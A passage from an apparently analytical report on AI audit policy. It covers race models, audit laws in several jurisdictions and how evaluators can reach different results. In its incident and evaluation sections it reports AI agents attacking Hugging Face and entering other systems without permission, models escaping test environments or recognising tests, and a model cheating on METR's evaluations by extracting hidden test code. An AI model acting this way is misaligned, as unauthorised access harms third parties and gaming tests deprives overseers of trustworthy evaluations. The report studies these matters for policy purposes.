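A second warning comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). It models two states that learn about a risky technology over time and repeatedly choose whether to deploy it. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both. In one example with fairly low enmity, the states could hold back while one of them was behind, as long as each use of the most powerful version carried a risk of disaster above about 20%. Below about 17%, they always deployed it. Safety work that cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, although further cuts did reduce the danger. An audit that leads to a modest repair could have the same effect if it persuades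 governments to use a system they would otherwise have left alone.

In the same model, Stafford and colleagues found that the effect of falling behind depends on how hostile and capable the laggard is. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile one gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, then becomes more careful if it catches up. If the leading country slowed down for audits and its rival caught up, the world could therefore become safer or more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the finding that some laggards take more risks. In its laboratory experiment, participants who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often.

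Governments' beliefs about the danger can also change the kind of game they are in. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms race if the risk of disaster is low and restrain themselves out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how bad the states think losing control would be. If they think it bad enough, both pause. If they think it less bad, both may race, the leader may pause while the laggard races, or both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence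 until scientists agree it is safe.

Fear of losing the AI race can discourage a government from requiring audits. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

In some of these models, slowing down unilaterally still reduces the risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI companies with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project that Gan treats as the top of a range. If one company almost stops its capability research, the other two also slow down, but by less, cutting the share of computing power they devote to it from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%. If a common rule made all three slow down as much as the first, the chance would fall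 to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction possible under the rule.

Gan also applied the model to the White House accord, under which companies accept audits but no limit on speed. If the companies responded by raising the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though they would keep racing.

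These models deal mostly with stopping or cutting corners, and an audit is a smaller step than either. An audit that runs alongside the company's own testing may delay the release by only weeks. A country that only buys frontier models isn't in the race and risks little more than getting them late. So the fear of slowing down while others don't is a much better argument against a long pause than against an audit. It is strongest for a government whose developers are narrowly ahead or behind.

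### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Governments disagree about how capable AI can become before it is dangerous. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that uncertainty about where danger begins is especially harmful.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay somewhere in a range, such as 145 to 155 or 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. The students announced how many chips they planned to buy and then decided how many to actually buy.

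When the threshold was certain, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups bought enough chips to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups failed. The share of students who contributed at least as much as they had pledged also fell, from 98% when the threshold was certain to 55% for the 140 to 160 range and 18% for the widest range.

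Cooperation collapsed when an extra chip cost a player more than it was expected to save. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip raises the group's chance of being safe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to a player who would otherwise lose €15. If the range is 20 chips wide, a chip is worth only €0.75. Cooperation should break down once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, and it did. Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter less. Cooperation survived that kind of uncertainty in an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

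The experiment suggests that audits could greatly reduce governments' uncertainty about which level of capability is dangerous and still do little for cooperation. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty, and the groups still failed. They cooperated again only when the range was narrowed to 10. Cooperation on AI may be even harder, because the students knew the range, while governments disagree about that too. On the other hand, governments meet repeatedly and can punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions to keep countries in compliance.

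### Do governments have to agree on the risk first?

Governments don't have to agree about the risks of AI to require audits, because they have other reasons to want them. A tax office that buys an AI system needs to know whether it leaks taxpayers' records. If an AI agent damages a customer's computers, a court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and an independent audit from before the accident would help. A government that thinks loss of control is fanciful may still worry that a rival will steal its companies' best model, and an auditor can check who has access to it. Companies may pay for audits voluntarily because banks and hospitals won't buy from them otherwise.

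A government can add these benefits to the left side of the break-even rule. Suppose Corin's government puts the probability of severe harm at only 0.1%. With the original values of L and r, audits would save Corin $0.2 billion in expected losses. If they also brought $0.4 billion in benefits from safer purchases, easier lawsuits and better security, the total would be $0.6 billion. That is too little to justify Corin's own $2 billion programme but enough to justify accepting foreign audits for $0.5 billion.

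But these audits might be narrow. A tax office cares about the version of the model it buys and has no reason to examine a more capable model that the developer uses only for its own research. An alarmed government may care most about the research model. Two governments that disagree about the risk can both require audits, but they will find it harder to agree on what the auditor should examine and what should happen after a bad result.

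Agreement about the risk isn't sufficient either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams know how cutting safety affects the chance of disaster, and they cut it anyway. All the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment knew the size of the loss and the range of the threshold. They failed because of their incentives, and governments with identical forecasts could fail for the same reason. Governments that agree on p may also disagree about whether auditors can find the danger, or may be so alarmed that they would rather ban a model than test it.

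### The case against early audits

Sceptics worry that audits will protect the companies that already dominate the market. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who say the same of government efforts to slow frontier AI in general. A $1 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. Large companies can also send experts to help write the criteria, which may then describe what those companies already do. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, audits would almost certainly damage competition in return for a speculative benefit.

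A government can avoid much of this by requiring full audits only from developers close to the state of the art, who already spend far more than $1 million on a model. It could also pay for audits of smaller firms. It is harder to stop large companies from shaping the criteria, because they employ many of the people who understand the technology.

False assurance is a more serious problem. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the realistic auditor from the table gives it a clean report, the chance is still about 2.4%. Customers who hear only that the model passed may connect it to more of their systems and give it more freedom. If this made the harm from a dangerous model five times as large, the expected loss would be $9 billion, the same as if the government had admitted the model without an audit. If customers became even more careless, the audit would do net harm. Today's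 auditors might also miss more than one dangerous model in five, since some models can recognise a test and behave differently. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that governments should wait for better methods.

The main reply is that customers already rely on these models, often with little more than the developer's word that they are safe, so an honest but limited audit may replace an even weaker assurance. Auditors also need practice, and governments that wait until the danger is obvious may have to depend on people who have never examined a frontier developer. This reply is persuasive only if auditors state plainly in their reports what they didn't test and when the findings expire. A government that fears false assurance could begin by requiring audits without treating a clean report as permission to sell, or agree now to duties that start only when AI reaches a specified level of capability.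 It could then compare the auditors' reports with later incidents to get a first real estimate of r.

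## What audit rules have governments adopted, and do they follow their views of the risk?

Few governments require an audit like the ones that Arden, Brava and Corin ordered. Many countries had adopted AI rules by December 2026, but most of these rules leave testing to the developer, a government laboratory, or an outside evaluator who sees only the model. Illinois is the clearest exception, because its law requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year.

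| Rule | Who must comply | Who examines | Who sees the results | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | The developer; outside evaluators under the code; the European Commission if it chooses | The Commission; sometimes the public, in summary | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
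| White House accord | Six US companies | An auditor or evaluator that the company picks | A committee of the company's board | Voluntary, no penalties; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | An independent auditor, every year | The law includes rules on publishing the results | Binding; signed 6 July 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | The state keeps a register of auditors | Depends on the audit | Unregistered auditors may not work |
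| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Mainly the developer | The public sees safety plans; the state gets incident reports | Binding from 1 January 2027, with fines |
| UK government testing | Nobody | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | The company and the government; the public sees some findings | No statute |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies offering generative AI to the public | The company or a firm it hires, then the regulator | The regulator; the public can see which services it has registered | Binding since August 2023 |
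| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI companies, with extra duties for the largest models | Mainly the developer | The science ministry | Binding since January 2026, with small fines |

### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so most of the leading developers it covers are American. Every company it covers must keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.

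The Act does not specify who should run these tests. Developers that sign the voluntary 2025 code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models for the four dangers in the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the leading US developers signed in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

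A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been fully assessed. It can also skip it if it searched for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies could rely on this exception often.

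Even when the evaluators take part, they only test a model, while a level 2 auditor would also look at incident records, sample the training logs and interview staff. The Commission itself can order the deepest examination that EU law allows, appointing independent experts and demanding access to a model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

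For most high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, the Act instead has developers check their own compliance once the postponed duties take effect. Outside bodies will assess some products, and the Act lets the EU accept bodies from countries with which it has an agreement.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft also train large models but did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

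The accord's wording gives the auditor a narrow job. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which says the auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose Quillon, the fictional developer, relies on a filter designed to catch half of all requests for help with hacking. If the filter catches half, an auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended.

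The accord also has no rules on conflicts of interest. Desai points out that a company could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord has the companies meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, instead of setting a single testing method. The companies also acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

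Deadlines first appeared on 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House published a statement. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the same statement as saying that the companies will also announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by 31 December, though they don't have to have the controls in place by then.

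Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will check. There is no deadline for standards on how to audit. The participants only stressed that such standards are important, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper report. They also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that leading developers set up, so the companies under audit will have a large say in the criteria. A foreign government that received one of these audit reports in early 2027 might struggle to tell which standards the auditor had applied.

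### The American states

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the state laws. The coalition is an advocacy group with a stake in these laws, since its experts commented on the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year and sets rules on access to the results, retention periods, and publication. The developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before it releases a new or modified frontier model. These other duties make the audit more useful, because an auditor can compare the developer's conduct with a published plan and outsiders can judge whether the plan was strict enough.

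California has started by regulating auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Under SB 813, a state agency is to bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for what California calls independent verification organisations. Neither measure requires developers to hire an auditor. An earlier law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027.

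New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq. The act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

The states adopted their 2026 laws despite federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework For Artificial Intelligence"*. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for some federal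 broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois still passed its audit requirement.

### Britain and China

The UK has very little law on examining frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' agreement, a developer that refuses breaks no law, and the government has no special power to delay a model's release. The institute still has a lot of practical experience. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on its evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference.

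China requires a company to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company can assess itself or hire an outside firm, and the regulator decides whether to register the service.

TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published detailed testing criteria in 2024. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Several of the risks are political, such as content that undermines national unity, and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy.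 China therefore has a compulsory check before launch, with a numerical pass mark, which the EU and the United States lack. But a model could pass while having dangerous abilities that none of the questions reveals.

China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on services that imitate human companions, and it has issued guidance on AI agents.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

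South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report to the science ministry. Companies must try to get outside certification for uses with a high impact on people's lives or rights, but they are not required to obtain it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

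Japan's 2025 law promotes AI research and use. It has no penalties, but the government can investigate problems and give companies guidance. Singapore offers voluntary testing, including what the World Internet Conference calls a "generative AI evaluation sandbox", where developers and testers can try out evaluation methods.

### A study of 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the World Internet Conference's report of November 2026, makes a wider comparison of 24 countries, including the United States, China, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Brazil and three EU members (France, Germany and Italy). Its research team looked for evidence of 130 facts about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute, and grouped them into 22 indicators. The team counted laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other actions from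 January 2024 to that date.

For each indicator, a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. The report describes a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". More than 40% of the countries (ten) have them for independent verification and continuing compliance checks. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) have them for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity".

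The conditions for tier A are much looser than requiring AI audits or accepting foreign ones, so these results do not show that ten countries do the first and seven do the second. For independent verification, a country needs an official assessment scheme, which can be a voluntary testing programme, plus either continuing supervision or at least one published finding. Only tier S requires a law that makes some AI systems undergo outside assessment before use, and this law need not cover frontier models or the companies that make them.

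The indicator for mutual recognition matches its name even less closely. A country reaches tier A if it has taken part in a joint investigation or shared information with another government about AI, has made a legal ruling on a foreign AI provider, and either accepts cross-border complaints or reviews foreign services before they enter its market. For example, a country that joined a neighbour's investigation of a foreign chatbot, fined the company, and has an office for cross-border complaints would be in tier A even if it recognised no foreign audits or certificates. Tier S does require the country's accreditation body to have signed an international recognition arrangement, but these arrangements cover accreditation in general. Based on the study's figures, the number of countries that recognise foreign audits of frontier AI could therefore be far below seven, or even zero.

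Governments differ in what they can do after a bad audit. Only five of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for controlling the deployment of AI. Those tiers require, among other things, arrangements for intervening in a system's operation and a recent case of authorities starting to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system. Some of the other 19 countries may have had such a case but missed a different condition, so we can't tell from these tiers how many governments have ever intervened.

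The writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the World Internet Conference, which has its headquarters in Beijing. The contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other Chinese developers covered by Chinese rules, as well as BSI and the French safety group SaferAI. Some contributors have an interest in how their country's rules appear, but the group published its conditions in full, so readers can identify the loose ones.

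The researchers relied on public information and chose countries partly because such information was available. A "no" means only that they found no evidence, so secretive governments may do more than the study shows. EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one EU law can add three countries to a total. State laws can also count towards a national result, so Illinois's audit requirement may improve the US result even though the federal government opposes such laws. The study does not count the accord, which came a month too late.

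### Do the rules follow the stated risks?

If governments acted on their stated views, those that warn most about severe dangers would require the most thorough independent audits. The EU roughly fits this pattern, since its rules cover both of its main concerns, rights and catastrophic dangers. The code's evaluators also test for the same four dangers that the Commission wants developers to consider.

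The UK's audit rules don't follow its government's view of the risk, because the government's concern about severe dangers has not led to a law requiring developers to cooperate with audits. China's rules follow its government's views only in part. TC260 has warned about models that deceive their evaluators and escape human control, but a developer can pass the compulsory pre-launch test by controlling what a chatbot says. That test addresses another of the government's stated concerns, illegal information.

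The US federal government is the most surprising case, because Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax in the same month that he signed an accord under which companies monitor their models' alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend). On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball likewise concluded, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the United States was sticking to self-regulation.

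The break-even rule explains how a sceptical government could sign such an accord. The accord created no agency, delayed no product by law and cost the government almost nothing. When the cost of audits is close to zero, even a very small probability of harm justifies them. Trump's signature is therefore weak evidence that he had become more worried. The administration's earlier objections were largely about cost. The White House fact sheet from June 2026 lists among the president's achievements a plan to remove "onerous regulations" and an order against a "costly compliance regime" of state laws.

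This test has two weaknesses. First, governments name so many dangers that one can nearly always find a stated worry to match a rule after the fact, as with illegal information in China. Second, if a law is the only evidence of what lawmakers believe, it can't also show that they acted on those beliefs. Illinois's legislators, for example, presumably take catastrophic risk seriously, but this is inferred from their law. The UK and the US federal government are more informative cases because their officials stated their views separately from their rules, then acted in ways those statements would not have predicted.

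### Incidents

Governments may respond more to accidents than to forecasts. On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began a three-day attack on Hugging Face, a US platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported that a model had reached outside its test environment.

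The White House accord was signed eleven weeks after the attack. One of its few specific demands is that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the White House repeated this concern in its December statement. The match between the incidents and the text is good evidence that the incidents influenced what the accord contains, but weaker evidence that they caused the accord. In the weeks before the signing, Amodei called for slower development, other executives supported him, a Senate investigation of OpenAI began, and the midterm elections were approaching. Any of these might have led the White House to act.

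The attack cannot explain Illinois's law, because the governor signed it on 6 July, five days before the attack began. The two Californian bills are also older, dating from February 2025. European lawmakers added the EU's duties for general-purpose models to a draft even earlier, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and China issued its rules for generative AI within eight months of that release. A popular product, rather than a disaster, seems to have prompted both.

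Incidents don't always lead to laws, either. In August 2026, a Chinese model got round the restrictions of the UK institute's test environment. The UK still had no frontier AI bill in September, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill that month. Legislation can take years, so the incident may yet influence British law.

### Companies, legal traditions and capacity

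The accord looks like what a successful lobby would produce. It is voluntary, and the companies choose their auditors and help write the standards. An earlier example is California's SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but several large developers opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His stated reason was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Nobody outside his office can know how much the companies' opposition mattered.

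Companies sometimes lobby for rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a proposal that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI wanted Congress to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach known as "reverse federalism". A company that sells nationwide may prefer one binding federal rule to several different state ones, particularly if the federal rule prevents states from adopting stricter ones. OpenAI made the proposal more than a month before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it had reasons to want federal rules that were unrelated to that incident.

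Legal tradition seems to explain the form of a government's rules better than whether it adopts them. The EU has long regulated toys and machinery by setting safety requirements and having products assessed against them, and the AI Act follows this pattern. China registered websites and algorithms before it registered chatbots. American law already requires listed companies to hire outside auditors, who report to a board committee. National Law Review notes that the accord resembles such arrangements in finance and other industries. But Illinois requires an annual audit and New York does not, although the two states share most of this legal tradition.

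Some governments may lack the staff to audit AI systems. In the 24-country study, the 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones. Across all the countries, 51% of the ratings for laws and institutions were in the top two tiers, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation. Writing a national AI strategy is much quicker than recruiting people who can examine a frontier model, and the World Internet Conference links uneven progress on testing to its dependence on specialists, tools and steady funding.

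A government's capacity to test models may also affect who examines them. The UK can test models itself, so it has less need to make companies hire auditors. Illinois has no comparable institute, and its law leaves the work and expense to developers and private firms. This approach could appeal to other governments that lack their own experts, provided there are enough competent auditors. Otherwise, Illinois's requirement may produce a lot of paperwork without uncovering many problems.

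Having AI developers within its borders could make a government either more or less likely to require audits. It has more to lose if audits slow its companies down, but it can also get access to them more easily. Illinois, which adopted the stricter audit rule, is home to none of the leading US developers, most of which are based in California. The EU has few frontier developers and gave itself the power to impose the largest fines. Both could expect much of the cost to fall on companies elsewhere. China is a clear exception, because its compulsory assessments apply to its own developers. California is a partial exception, because it also regulates its own developers but has not required audits.

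### What so few cases can show

With only about ten governments to compare, researchers cannot work out how much each explanation matters. Suppose a researcher asks five yes-or-no questions about each government: whether it fears severe harm, has experienced an incident, faces strong lobbying, has technical capacity, and is home to leading developers. The answers can combine in 32 ways, far more than the number of governments. The EU and Japan, for example, differ in too many ways for anyone to say which of them explains their different rules.

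The cases also influence each other. New York's governor agreed to changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, and OpenAI's proposal would copy state laws into a federal one. Two similar laws may therefore reflect one decision that was then copied. The Transparency Coalition wrote about three states because they had acted on audits, so its article can't show what set them apart from states that hadn't.

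A single case can still refute a claim that a condition is always necessary or always sufficient. Illinois shows that a legislature can require audits without waiting for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The UK shows that a government can worry about severe dangers and be able to test for them without passing a law. The White House accord shows that a president can back independent audits while dismissing the danger that most alarms the audits' supporters.

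Comparisons within one country are the most informative because fewer other things differ. Illinois and California have the same federal government, deal with the same companies and passed their laws in the same year, so incidents and national politics explain little of the difference between their laws. The difference could come from where the developers are located, a governor's preferences or the order in which bills happened to reach a vote. California also went from the veto of an audit requirement in 2024 to a register of auditors in 2026. AI models became far more capable in those two years, so lawmakers may have come to see the risk differently. They may also have noticed that a law regulating auditors attracts less opposition than one regulating developers.

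## Would the same audit reach the same result in another country?

A government that relies on a foreign audit assumes its own auditors would have found much the same thing, which is often doubtful for frontier AI. Two competent and honest auditors can test the same model and report different results without either making a mistake.

AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, have studied this question together since 2024. Their network includes Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves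 out "safety", and a government that doubts the dangers of AI can help improve measurement without agreeing that they are serious.

### Why two competent auditors can disagree

Auditors in different countries may not be testing quite the same model. Developers update their models, and a company that runs a model for customers may store the model's parameters less precisely to save money, or limit how much text it can read at once. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns outside evaluators that different providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. Auditors must also decide whether to test with the safeguards on or off. If they are on, the model may refuse dangerous requests, and the auditor learns little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

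The result also depends on how hard the auditor tries. Evaluators call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". They might rewrite the instructions, give the model tools or let it reason for longer. More reasoning generally raises the score and costs more, so a well-funded auditor may find an ability that a poorer one misses. An auditor can also overstate a model's abilities by refining the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score. The network's guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends using 70% to 80% of the questions for refinement and keeping the rest for the final test.

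Then the auditor needs a scoring rule. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of five. An auditor who uses the average success rate will report 20%. An auditor who gives the model ten attempts and counts a single success as a pass has an 89% chance of recording that the model can do the task. The average suits a customer who wants a reliable product, while the ten-attempt rule suits a government worried about attackers who can keep trying.

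Models can also notice that they are in a test. In one of the network's exercises, testers asked an AI agent to invent a false identity and apply for a US social security number with it. The agent did so, but added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". A model that suspects a test may therefore behave better or worse than it would in real use. If one auditor's test is more realistic than another's, the same model may act differently in each. An auditor can't rule this out just because the model never mentions being tested.

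### One model, three scores

On 26 June 2026, METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its measurements of the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The result was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating (METR, 2026).

A 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that the length is how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. METR gives the agent software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a person a day and a half of work, but it might do much better or worse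 at biology.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

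| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | METR gives only the estimate, which is beyond its tasks' reliable range |

The way an auditor scores cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the auditor leaves out the four tasks where it cheated. An auditor can defend each choice. A company that wants working software would count cheating as failure, while a government worried about hacking may care more that the model found the hidden code and got it out.

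METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The standard method assumes that a model that cheated could not have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the confidence interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Counting those attempts as successes produces a figure far beyond the length of METR's tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR also believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a second auditor could use the same scoring rule and still get a different number.

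If the fictional Arden required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but not under the other two. METR did not rely on any of these figures when it judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It used other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An auditor's judgment can therefore stay the same even when a measurement changes with the method, but to accept that judgment, a foreign government would have to trust the company's scores and METR's reading of the trend.

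### What the institutes found when they tested together

The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Languages, 2025 | Agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK, Singapore | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK | The same nine |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two models as agents for fraud and data leaks; two others for hacking (all unnamed) |
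| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards, in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |
| Main differences between sites | Instructions, software, limits on answer length | Human markers; in two languages, also where the model ran | Human markers; for hacking, the randomness of answers, computing budget, instructions and tools |

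The pilot produced the most direct comparison. The three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, each with eight worked examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the US measured 96.4% accuracy and Singapore 89.9%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%. The UK's was 94.8%, 1.6 points below the American one, and the UK and US margins of error do not overlap. With a pass mark of 95%, the model would have passed in the US and failed in the UK, even after the teams had debugged the tests together.

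Differences in effort had a larger effect on the reading test, which included questions with no answer. The institutes wrote different instructions to see how much the wording mattered. The UK institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7.

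*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. Singapore ran the main tests, and people at each institute marked answers in languages they knew. Another AI model also marked the answers, and it disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. In one dispute, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The tested model explained what a laboratory would need and suggested getting legal advice. The AI marker accepted this answer because it included a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

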